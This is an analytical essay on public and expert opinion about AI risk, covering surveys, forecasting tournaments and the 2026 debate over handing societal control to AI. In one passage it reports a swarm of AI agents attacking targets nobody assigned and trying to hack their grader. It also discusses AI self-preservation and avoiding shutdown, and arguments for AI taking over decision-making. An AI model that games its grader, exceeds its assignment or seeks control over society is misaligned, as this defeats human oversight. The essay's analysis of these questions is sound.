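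People may also welcome AI when they have less to lose from change. Ipsos (2026) reports that people in the countries most worried about environmental collapse, such as Indonesia, Thailand and South Africa, were more likely than others to think AI's progress outweighs its harms. This fits the idea that dissatisfied people are more willing to take a risk on a new technology, though it doesn't prove it.

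Many people around the world are both hopeful and nervous about AI. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* reports that in 2025, 59% of people worldwide thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, while 52% said these products made them nervous. Those figures add up to 111%, so at least 11% agreed with both statements, and probably many more did.

### Which hopes do people share?

In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave and colleagues surveyed the British public about the four pairs of hopes and fears described earlier. Of the 1,078 online respondents, those who had heard of AI read eight statements in random order, without labels marking them as hopes or fears, and rated each from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited). The table counts scores of 8 to 10 as excited and 1 to 3 as concerned. The last column gives the share who thought the statement likely to come true.

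| Hope or fear | Statement, shortened | Excited | Concerned | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | AI revolutionises medicine so that we could live forever | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Inhumanity | AI enhances our bodies until we are more machine than human | 8% | 38% | 12% |
| Ease | Computers do more tasks for us | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Obsolescence | We rely on machines too much, and they replace people in jobs and relationships | 8% | 51% | 35% |
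| Gratification | AI becomes the perfect friend | 11% | 30% | 18% |
| Alienation | We come to prefer AI to other people | 8% | 51% | 18% |
| Dominance | Smarter weapons strengthen our military | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Uprising | Computers become more powerful than us | 7% | 45% | 30% |

Only ease and immortality excited more people than they worried, and for immortality the gap was just four percentage points. More than half of the respondents gave immortality a middle score. The statement about it also combines better medicine with living forever, so someone who wanted a cure for cancer but not eternal life had no good way to answer. Only 19% of the British respondents had heard of this hope, which matters so much to Kurzweil, while 55% had heard of the fear of obsolescence.

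Few people shared the supposed hopes of gratification and dominance. Many respondents expected AI to strengthen the military, but twice as many were concerned about this as were excited. Cave and colleagues suggest that people may not identify with "their" military or may object to machines that kill.

These answers predate ChatGPT, when a quarter of those who described AI in their own words mentioned robots. But Americans in 2026 seem to distinguish similarly between better science and the loss of human work. CBS News found optimism about scientific advances from AI and concern that it would take jobs. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, which reviews earlier American surveys, also reports optimism about some medical uses and worry about job losses.

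People also have concerns that the four pairs leave out. Park (2026), in *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*, reports that a Pew survey of 5,273 adults in October found a sharp rise in the share who expected AI to harm the environment and schools. Young adults drove much of this rise, and Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reports that their worries have kept growing. They may be wary because they are looking for their first jobs, even though they have more time to wait for a cure for ageing.

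### Do people think progress is automatic?

Many people seem to accept that technology will keep advancing but doubt that this will make life better. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports an online poll of more than 7,300 American adults in October. Those who expected AI to speed up economic growth outnumbered those who didn't by 10 percentage points, but pessimists outnumbered optimists by about 30 points on whether AI would create more jobs. An online poll is weaker evidence than the random samples Roser used, though the 40-point difference between these results is unlikely to come from sampling alone.

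In the British survey by Cave and colleagues, 62% disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. Some gave a deterministic reason, such as "Advances in technology will continuously happen regardless if it's negative or positive." Others, including one who asked "Who is going to ask me?", thought nobody would listen to them.

People who feel powerless over AI may still think a government could act. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press that he could do nothing to control AI and that "It's going to evolve," according to Fortune. Yet in an AP-NORC poll reported in the same article, about eight in ten Americans said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. This suggests that few of them think AI's path is completely fixed.

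### The good futures that people reject

Blue Rose Research polled slightly more than 2,000 American adults about futures that AI companies would count as success. In the results Teslo published, 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions. A world without work appealed to 20%, while 65% rejected it and 15% were unsure. Two-thirds took a negative view of a future run by AI, and 72% opposed legal rights for AI.

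Teslo is a critic of the AI companies' vision and sees a case for a pause if this future can't otherwise be avoided. Her views may affect which results she emphasises, though they don't make the numbers wrong. It is also hard to know what respondents imagined. A world without work could mean a long, comfortable retirement or a life on welfare. "All major decisions" is a strict standard, and someone could agree with it while wanting AI to plan bus routes and read X-rays.

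The poll suggests why ease was the most popular hope in Britain in 2019 but Americans now reject a world without work. The British statement described help with tasks, and people can welcome help without wanting to give up their jobs. Many look forward to retiring, but pensioners have usually worked first and still live among people who work. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), based on another survey of American adults, reports fears that AI will take the meaning out of work, and a generous income would not remove those fears.

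Optimists could reply that people are bad at predicting how they would feel about a life they have never tried. That is a fair reason not to treat the poll as a forecast of unhappiness, but a much weaker reason to ignore it, because getting used to a future is different from choosing it, as Joy's exchange with Danny Hillis showed.

Teslo notes that Anthropic's head of alignment puts the chance of human extinction above 10%, and argues that people are being asked to accept this risk for a future they don't want. Her argument works against anyone who offers a life without work as the main reward. But she claims only that Americans reject the social and economic side of these futures, and in the calculations by Jones and Bostrom the main reward was a longer life. A mother might hate a world without work and still accept it if AI would cure her child. A pollster could learn more by asking people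 what risk of extinction they would accept for an extra century of healthy life.

### Can stories about AI change people's minds?

Gault points out that Americans have recently heard a lot from AI evangelists and company insiders about AI ending all life on Earth. These stories may be one reason Americans are worried. Some critics object that talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI is already doing, such as spreading misinformation or reproducing bias.

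Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 British and the rest American. One group read no headlines, and each of the others read five, with short introductions, about AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate harms or its benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ in content but not in tone. Participants in the first experiment then rated what AI was capable of causing. Those in the second rated how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter, and those in the third gave all three ratings.

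Catastrophic headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. The average rating rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. A rise of 0.25 is equivalent to one reader in four moving up by one point. The effect is modest, but it came from only five headlines.

The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and after they corrected for the number of tests, this difference just missed statistical significance. In the third and largest experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophic ones, whatever they had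 read.

Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions soon after people read the headlines, so the experiments don't show the effects of reading such stories for years. They ran the experiments in the first half of 2024, well before the AI incidents and warnings of 2026. One group read hopeful headlines, but the paper gives detailed effects only for the catastrophic ones, so it is much better evidence about distraction than about whether optimistic stories persuade people.

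Changing what people believe is also different from getting them to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The paper suggests this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't easily connect extinction to their own lives. The evidence that thoughts of death shape opinions is weak, as the failed replications showed. A simpler explanation is that people thought job losses were more likely and knew what they would want a politician to do about them.

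This result could be consistent with Quinnipiac's finding that 73% were concerned about human survival, since a person can be concerned about extinction and still be more likely to write to a senator about her son's job. Opinion may also have changed in the ten months between the message test and the poll. Repeating the test now would help show which explanation is right.

Even if stories about extinction leave individuals just as worried about present harms, they could still distract institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result doesn't show how such stories affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. Unlike a voter, who can worry about both extinction and biased hiring software,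 a regulator with twenty inspectors has to decide how many to assign to each.

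## Why experts disagree about AI risk

Expert estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe range from almost zero to near certainty. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who puts it below 1%. Both know the field well and can read the same research. Either they interpret the evidence very differently, or they rely on beliefs they held before they looked at it.

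### Hope and fear in the same person

Most AI researchers are far from both extremes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports an October 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 people who had recently published in leading AI journals and conferences. Respondents had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. They then assigned probabilities to five kinds of long-run outcome for humanity, ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, such as human extinction.

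Of the researchers surveyed, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. That makes them optimists by Danaher's definition, but not necessarily by Königs's, which also depends on how bad the worst outcome would be. Among these optimists, 48% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, while 59% of the pessimists gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance. The median estimate for an extremely bad outcome was 5%.

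They also disagreed about how fast AI should advance. When asked what pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current pace and 39% a faster pace.

These answers are now three years old. In *FAQ*, an October 2025 defence of the survey's methods, Grace mentions a 2024 wave whose results were "coming soon". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still used the 2023 survey as its benchmark for what researchers think. It put the same question to 241 language models, but their answers are not an independent opinion because the models learned from what people have written.

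Experts are more hopeful than the public about AI's effects in general. When the Pew Research Center compared about 1,000 American AI experts with more than 5,000 ordinary adults in April 2025, 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, against 17% of the public. The gap was smaller in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), at 57.5% of experts to 42% of the public. The paper uses the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly questions AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events. Members of the public who agree to make forecasts about AI may be more interested in it than Pew's random sample, which might explain the smaller gap. But about two-thirds of both experts and the public expected AI to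 make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

### Who answers, and how pollsters ask

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the AI Impacts survey was biased towards alarm, because only about 15% of the researchers invited took part and people who worry about AI might be more willing to answer questions about it. Grace replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. She also looked at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

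This is a good answer to the charge that worried enthusiasts produced the result. But it also makes the result less impressive, because a researcher who can't remember ever thinking about a question is giving a first impression, however much she knows about neural networks.

Experts' estimates may also depend on how the question is worded. Grace describes a study in which some respondents first read examples of rare events, such as a one-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who gave percentages. Grace doubts that AI researchers overstate small risks in this way, because someone who thought the risk was tiny would more naturally write 0% or 1% than 5%. She is probably right about most of them. But the researchers' answers to other questions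 were inconsistent. On average they gave an even chance that machines would be able to do all human tasks by 2047, but all human jobs only by 2116, though a job is more or less a collection of tasks.

Grace also concedes that nobody knows exactly what respondents meant by an "extremely bad" outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a clearer question about AI directly causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population.

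The choice of experts makes an even larger difference. The table combines the 2023 survey with medians from a 2022 forecasting tournament and from the audience at a public Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The questions differ, so only large gaps between the groups are informative.

| Group | Question | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
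| Superforecasters | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Experts on existential risk in general | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 4.75% |
| AI researchers | AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 5% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | 40–60% |

In the tournament, the people who studied extinction professionally gave the highest estimates. Studying the risk may persuade people that it is large, or people who already think so may choose to study it. Both probably happen, and the average estimates are not enough to separate the two effects.

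### Eight weeks of argument

If experts disagree mainly because they have not heard each other's reasons, a long discussion should bring them closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes such a discussion, held in April and May 2023. The study later appeared in the journal Risk Analysis as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025). The organisers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. They found the concerned group through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded the project, and from members of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI as one of the world's most important problems.

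The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and by video. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant put in 31. Over the project, the sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the project's arguments were not what had changed their minds.

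Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Nor did they disagree about whether powerful AI was coming. Both groups put the chance of AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 at about 90%. They disagreed about four other things:

- how long AI would take to get far beyond humans in every field that matters
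- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone
- how well society would respond to the danger

The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. The groups may still disagree about more than timing. A 30% risk spread evenly over a thousand years would come to about 2.7% by 2100, more than twenty times the sceptics' estimate of an existential catastrophe. Part of the agreement must arise because the question included milder outcomes, or because some sceptics think the danger will grow later.

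The groups also started from different assumptions about how the world works. Sceptics assumed that it usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. Concerned participants thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after a more intelligent species, humans, arrived. They were also more willing to trust arguments with several steps, which sceptics considered a poor guide to the future.

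An argument with several steps can favour either side, depending on which outcome requires the steps. If a catastrophe requires five independent events, each with an even chance, its probability is about 3%. If survival requires all five instead, the probability of a catastrophe is about 97%. A reader of the institute's summary pointed out that the concerned group began its account of its own view by saying that many things must go right to avoid extinction. The sceptics' summary of that view omitted this claim, so perhaps they understood the other side a little less well than the organisers thought.

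The organisers also looked for "cruxes", questions due to be resolved by 2030 whose answers would change people's estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics said a real demonstration would persuade them more than theory had, and concerned participants said they would worry less if several more years passed without one. Even so, the organisers expected the answer to one of the top cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

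Both sides could give new evidence the same weight and still end up further apart in percentage points. Suppose both saw a result that was ten times as likely if AI was going to cause a catastrophe as if it wasn't. By the standard rule for updating probabilities, the median sceptic would go from 0.1% to about 1%, and the median concerned participant from 25% to 77%. The result would have to be 333 times as likely, rather than ten, to bring the sceptic up to the 25% at which the concerned participant started.

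The project had 22 participants, whom the organisers chose because they disagreed, so it can't show how easily experts in general change their minds. For both groups, a very informative crux was whether their own peers would change their estimates, which suggests that arguments weren't the only influence on their estimates. Following peers can be sensible, since a respected colleague may have noticed something, but it also lets a whole group stay wrong.

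Two experts may give different estimates of the risk even when they know the same things. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, gives the example of a six-sided die with a star on one face. Three other faces might have stars, but nobody has seen them. Someone asked how confident to be that a star will come up might count only the known star and answer one in six. Another person, asked whether a star could come up, might count every face that may have one and answer four in six. A sceptic who counts only the dangers researchers have demonstrated could differ in much the same way from a pessimist who counts every danger researchers haven't ruled out.

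### Does knowing the safety research make experts worry?

To find out whether sceptics of AI risk simply don't know the arguments for it, Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 replied. Their beliefs formed two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that people can always turn off, while others expected it to become an agent with drives for self-preservation and control.

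Many experts knew little about AI safety research. Only 21% of those surveyed said they knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek many of the same things, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. Experts who knew the idea better were less likely to think that others overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity statistically accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. The difference was clearer for "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among those familiar with it, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

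Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity more than from real disagreement. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Field also recruited most of his safety researchers through a safety fellowship, and they both knew the terms and worried a lot. About ten such people among the 111 surveyed could produce much of a weak correlation between familiarity and worry.

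In a more direct test of whether reading changes opinions, he randomly assigned each participant one of four texts. Three, including Bill Joy's essay, contained warnings, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Opinions hardly changed, whichever text people read. But a short passage is a weak test, and only 87 people continued past it, or about 22 per text, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

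The AI Impacts survey gives another reason to doubt that ignorance explains much of the disagreement. Researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave risk estimates similar to, or somewhat higher than, those of researchers who had barely thought about them. Safety researchers suspect that sceptics haven't read the safety literature, while 55% of the survey's respondents said that people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

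### A disagreement about history?

Fisher and Severini argue that debates about AI's future depend more on views of history and technological change than on technical facts. They focus on whether AI will transform society at all, a question that comes before whether it will be good or bad. They call people who expect this transformation "transformationalists" and the rest "skeptics". In their account, the two camps disagree about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict technology, and whether innovation will speed up.

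They picture the last of these as a race between innovations and bottlenecks, the unsolved problems in one field that hold up progress in others. If innovations come faster than bottlenecks, progress accelerates towards something like Kurzweil's Singularity. If bottlenecks come faster, progress stagnates, and if both come at the same rate, growth stays steady. Economists such as Daron Acemoglu, who refuses to forecast AI's effects more than ten years ahead, put much more weight on bottlenecks than Kurzweil does.

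Some of Field's respondents reasoned as Fisher and Severini would expect. When he asked what was wrong with the text they had read, one compared its reasoning to Kurzweil's, and another objected that past trends can't be used to predict the future. Neither answer required special knowledge of AI. The gap between 2045 and 2450 in the adversarial collaboration also looks like a disagreement about how fast the world can change.

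Fisher and Severini add that expert surveys can hide such assumptions. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's arguments and relied on polls of experts instead. But about 68% of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run, where many attendees may already have believed in a coming Singularity. The polls may therefore have reflected Kurzweil's view rather than provided independent support for Bostrom's dates.

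They go too far in claiming that the three questions are not open to scientific proof. Few forecasts can be proved, but evidence can still count for or against them. For example, some economists expected AI to be much less useful for work whose results are hard to measure. METR's finding that models are improving on such tasks too is evidence against that forecast, though not decisive. The question about biology may not matter much, because a machine that can do a scientist's job will change society even if it isn't really intelligent.

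The thesis also does not fully explain the disagreement about extinction. Both sides in the adversarial collaboration expected powerful AI this century, and most of them were probably transformationalists by Fisher and Severini's standard. Their estimates of the danger still differed by a factor of more than a hundred.

### What evidence has changed

In other cases, evidence has clearly changed experts' minds. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey, conducted after ChatGPT came out, they moved that date to 2047. The date had moved by only one year in the previous six years.

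LEAP found a similar change more recently. Its members rate AI's likely importance by 2040 on a scale devised by Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters started out more sceptical, and their average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

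The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, changed its forecasts more sharply. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 gave the unanimous view that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development a great deal. Previously, even the earliest forecast gave only an even chance of it arriving before 2029. The main evidence for the change was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company. In 2025, two of the project's forecasters had moved their dates later, so they don't seem to treat all news as a sign that AI is coming sooner. A defender of Fisher and Severini could still say that the forecasters find the estimate so persuasive because they already believe faster AI research leads quickly to superintelligence.

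Experts who see the same trend differ in how far they trust it. In spring 2026 the median LEAP expert gave even odds that by 2030 an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028. While the survey was still open, METR reported a model that could already succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about three hours. At the doubling time of 3.6 months that METR reported in November, going from three hours to eight would take about five months, though that figure was for a 50% success rate and different tasks. So the experts either expected progress to slow a lot or didn't think the trend was a good guide.

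Track records might show whose outlook to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 forecasts from the 2022 tournament that had come due by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. This is a reason to distrust the sceptics on how fast AI will improve. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, because someone who underestimates AI's mathematical ability may still be right that it won't cause extinction.

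Estimates of AI's danger have changed far less than estimates of how soon human-level AI will arrive. In the AI Impacts surveys, the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Respondents answered that question assuming human-level AI would arrive, so expecting it sooner wouldn't necessarily change their answers. But the median was also 5% in 2022 and 2023 when respondents estimated the chance of extinction or disempowerment without that assumption. In LEAP, superforecasters now expect human-level AI slightly sooner than experts do, yet 70% of the superforecasters think AI's effect on the United States will be positive, compared with 57.5% of the experts.

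Experts disagree about AI risk partly because researchers can test models' abilities every few months, but nobody can observe how a superintelligence would treat people until one exists. As a result, people's earlier attitudes influence whether they expect powerful AI to be good much more than when they expect it to arrive.

### Moods, careers and money

In a 2023 interview with MIT Technology Review, Geoffrey Hinton said that whether people expect superintelligence to be good or bad depends very much on whether they are optimists or pessimists. Partly as a joke, he attributed his own fear to being "mildly depressed", and he claimed that mildly depressed people usually judge risks correctly. Psychologists once had some evidence for that claim, but a 2022 attempt to repeat the best-known experiment did not reproduce its result.

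Hinton's history suggests that mood is only part of the explanation. He had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but he changed his mind after seeing what large language models could do. A gloomy temperament may help explain why this frightened him when it excited others, but it doesn't explain why he revised his estimate.

Other people attribute their opponents' views to self-interest, ideology or error. Marc Andreessen called some of those who warn about AI "self-interested opportunists", meaning executives who want regulation to keep out competitors. The critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace optimism about AI to a political ideology friendly to authoritarianism. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) classifies sceptics' arguments by "the type of mistaken thinking involved". This assumes that the sceptics are mistaken, and a sceptic could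 classify warnings about AI in the same way.

Both sides have something to gain. An engineer with shares in an AI company will be richer if the public thinks AI is safe and useful, while a safety researcher will find it easier to get grants if people think it is dangerous. She may also find it flattering to believe the danger is real, because her work could then be among the most important in history. Superforecasters have less at stake, but they earned their reputations on questions about the next few years, where it usually works to assume slow change. Tournament organisers also can't select people for their record at predicting extinction.

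Differences between professional groups only partly support the suspicion that financial interest shapes experts' views of AI risk. On a scale from 1 to 5, Field's industry respondents gave an average of 3.57 to the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks, and his safety researchers gave 1.57. But academics, who usually have a smaller financial stake in the answer, averaged 3.27. Grace likewise found that industry and university researchers both had median estimates of at least 5% for extinction or a similar disaster. If pay determined what people believed, these two groups should differ more.

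Career choice probably affects expert opinion more than pay does, because it determines who becomes an expert. Few people spend years building a technology they expect to be useless or harmful, which may be one reason Pew's experts were so much more hopeful than the public. AI researchers are also mostly men. Women made up only about one in ten of the researchers AI Impacts tried to reach, and they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. Among Pew's experts, 63% of the men but only 36% of the women thought AI would be good for the country. If as many women as men worked in AI, the average expert might sound considerably less optimistic without any change in the evidence.

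People who speak against their own interest deserve more attention, though they can still be wrong. Hinton left Google in 2023 and said he wanted to speak freely about AI's dangers, so Andreessen's charge of self-interest doesn't fit him well. It could fit a chief executive who warns about AI while selling it, since the warning also makes the product sound powerful to investors. To know whether the executive means it, we would have to see whether the company accepts rules that cost it money.

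## Speed up, hand over, keep control or stop

People who agree about how dangerous AI is can still disagree about what to do. Most proposals amount to one of four policies: build more powerful AI as fast as possible, hand control of society to an AI that people trust, develop AI while keeping humans in charge, or stop developing it. Optimists and pessimists can each support any of the four, depending on their other beliefs.

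| Policy | Hopeful reason | Fearful reason | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up | AI will save lives, so delay costs lives | Less careful rivals will get there first | Waiting would do little to make AI safer |
| Hand over | A wise AI would run the world better than people do | People with superintelligent tools would destroy one another | People can tell whether an AI deserves their trust before it takes over |
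| Keep control | AI will let people do far more of what they choose | An AI in charge might never give power back | People can supervise systems cleverer than they are, and can afford to |
| Stop | Waiting secures the benefits for later | Nobody knows how to align a superintelligence | Governments can enforce a halt and use the time well |

Dario Amodei expects AI to fit a century of medical progress into a decade, yet in September 2026 he published "We Must Pace the Frontier". *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Brittney Ball, 2026) describes what changed his mind. He still thinks the 2023 call for a pause came too early, because studying those models for signs of later dangers was like experimenting on bacteria to learn human psychology. But AI systems have since begun helping to build their successors, including at Anthropic. A swarm of OpenAI's agents also attacked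 targets nobody had assigned them and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei could change his mind without expecting less from AI, because someone who thinks AI will cure cancer has more to lose than a sceptic if a badly made system ruins everything.

Fear leads some people to speed up instead. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that the essayist Scott Alexander supports a worldwide pause but also wants to keep open what he calls Plan C, in which the AI companies that care most about alignment race ahead of the others. These companies would pause when their systems were about to become dangerous, use their lead to make the systems safe, and release the result just before the rest caught up. Alexander therefore objects to campaigns that rely mainly on persuading employees to quit and sound the alarm.

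In *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that Plan C is in practice the same as open, nationalistic acceleration, because in both the good side hurries so that the bad side doesn't win. He is right about the race, since a rival can't see good intentions and most companies think they are the careful ones. But only Plan C includes a pause at the end. That pause can last only as long as the lead, so Plan C fails if the lead is three months and the safety work takes a year.

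### The handover dispute

Alexander has also defended handover, in which humans survive but deliberately give AI control over society's direction. His essay "Against Against Handover" describes several versions. In the one he labels "God", people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned, and ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, thinks Alexander favours this version. One argument for such a broad instruction is that a narrower one would contain our own mistakes. But the same instruction could be catastrophic if the AI were badly aligned.

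In her essay, published on 11 November, Teslo objected that even in this hopeful future, people would be well cared for but would no longer direct their civilisation. She asked how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent, and at what point most of humanity would consent. She also quoted an unnamed employee of a large AI company, who said handover was not his preferred outcome but that he saw no other option once superintelligence arrived. He thought nobody could now stop it from arriving, and he preferred handover to everyone dying.

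In an October lecture, Dean Ball of OpenAI had already named this attitude, saying the industry had reached a "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the driving force in society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he said people share this view because they think the change is inevitable, not because they think it is good, and that he despised the view. On 18 November, OpenAI published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the views were his own.

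Two other executives spoke out in the same month, without naming Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea". Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on X that "we should not be okay" with a handover of society.

On 25 November, Axios connected these remarks to Anthropic. Its report, *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026), cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, who said some Anthropic employees agreed that humanity will, and often should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. It also cited Amodei's public statements. He had told the New York Times that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", and had suggested elsewhere that AI might one day direct human researchers or distribute economic resources. But he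 had also said there would be many cases where people want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. The report summarised the thinking of "Amodei and others" in Mills's words, not Amodei's: once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters better than people, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical.

The report also mentioned an old Anthropic slide, revealed in a court case, that described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz traces the slide to 2023 and doubts that the company fully approved it.

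Amodei replied the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that AI should answer to "legitimate democratic processes". He distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it finish a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and said the Axios report had blurred the two. He accused rivals who talked about human control of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", since they were building much the same products. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with this criticism. Axios stood by its report.

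The denial and the report are largely compatible. Mills's sources described giving AI "some decision-making power", but Amodei was denying the headline, which was about surrendering free will. Almost everyone who uses AI lets it make some decisions. Mowshowitz points out that he does so whenever he lets Claude write code. Amodei cited his earlier calls for democratic oversight, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his previous remarks on the topic, presumably the ones Axios had listed.

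Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that readers can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Williams also repeats Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, though this is one observer's impression, not a survey result. But Mowshowitz found the denial consistent with everything he knew of Amodei's public statements. Jan Leike of Anthropic has also disavowed the silent consensus.

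Mowshowitz complains that the companies reject handover without having a better plan. As far as he can tell, every alternative except not building superintelligence is either worse or too unstable to last. If he is right, Amodei and Altman could be sincere in rejecting handover and still end up presiding over one.

### If AI decides better, must people let it decide?

The argument that Mills summarised deserves an answer whoever holds it. Its premises are that AI will make better decisions than people and that it is irrational to prefer worse decisions. Its supporters point to self-driving cars, arguing that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less.

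Cars are an unusually easy case because nearly everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better, and companies can count them. Americans have roughly one road death for every 80 million miles they drive. An equally dangerous fleet of self-driving cars would have only a 5% chance of covering 240 million miles without a death, so such a record would be good evidence that the cars were safer. Nobody can gather such evidence about handing over a civilisation, because it would happen only once. Success is also harder to define when people disagree about how much growth to give up for equality. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi doubt that even human-level AI promises a truly post-human bureaucracy.

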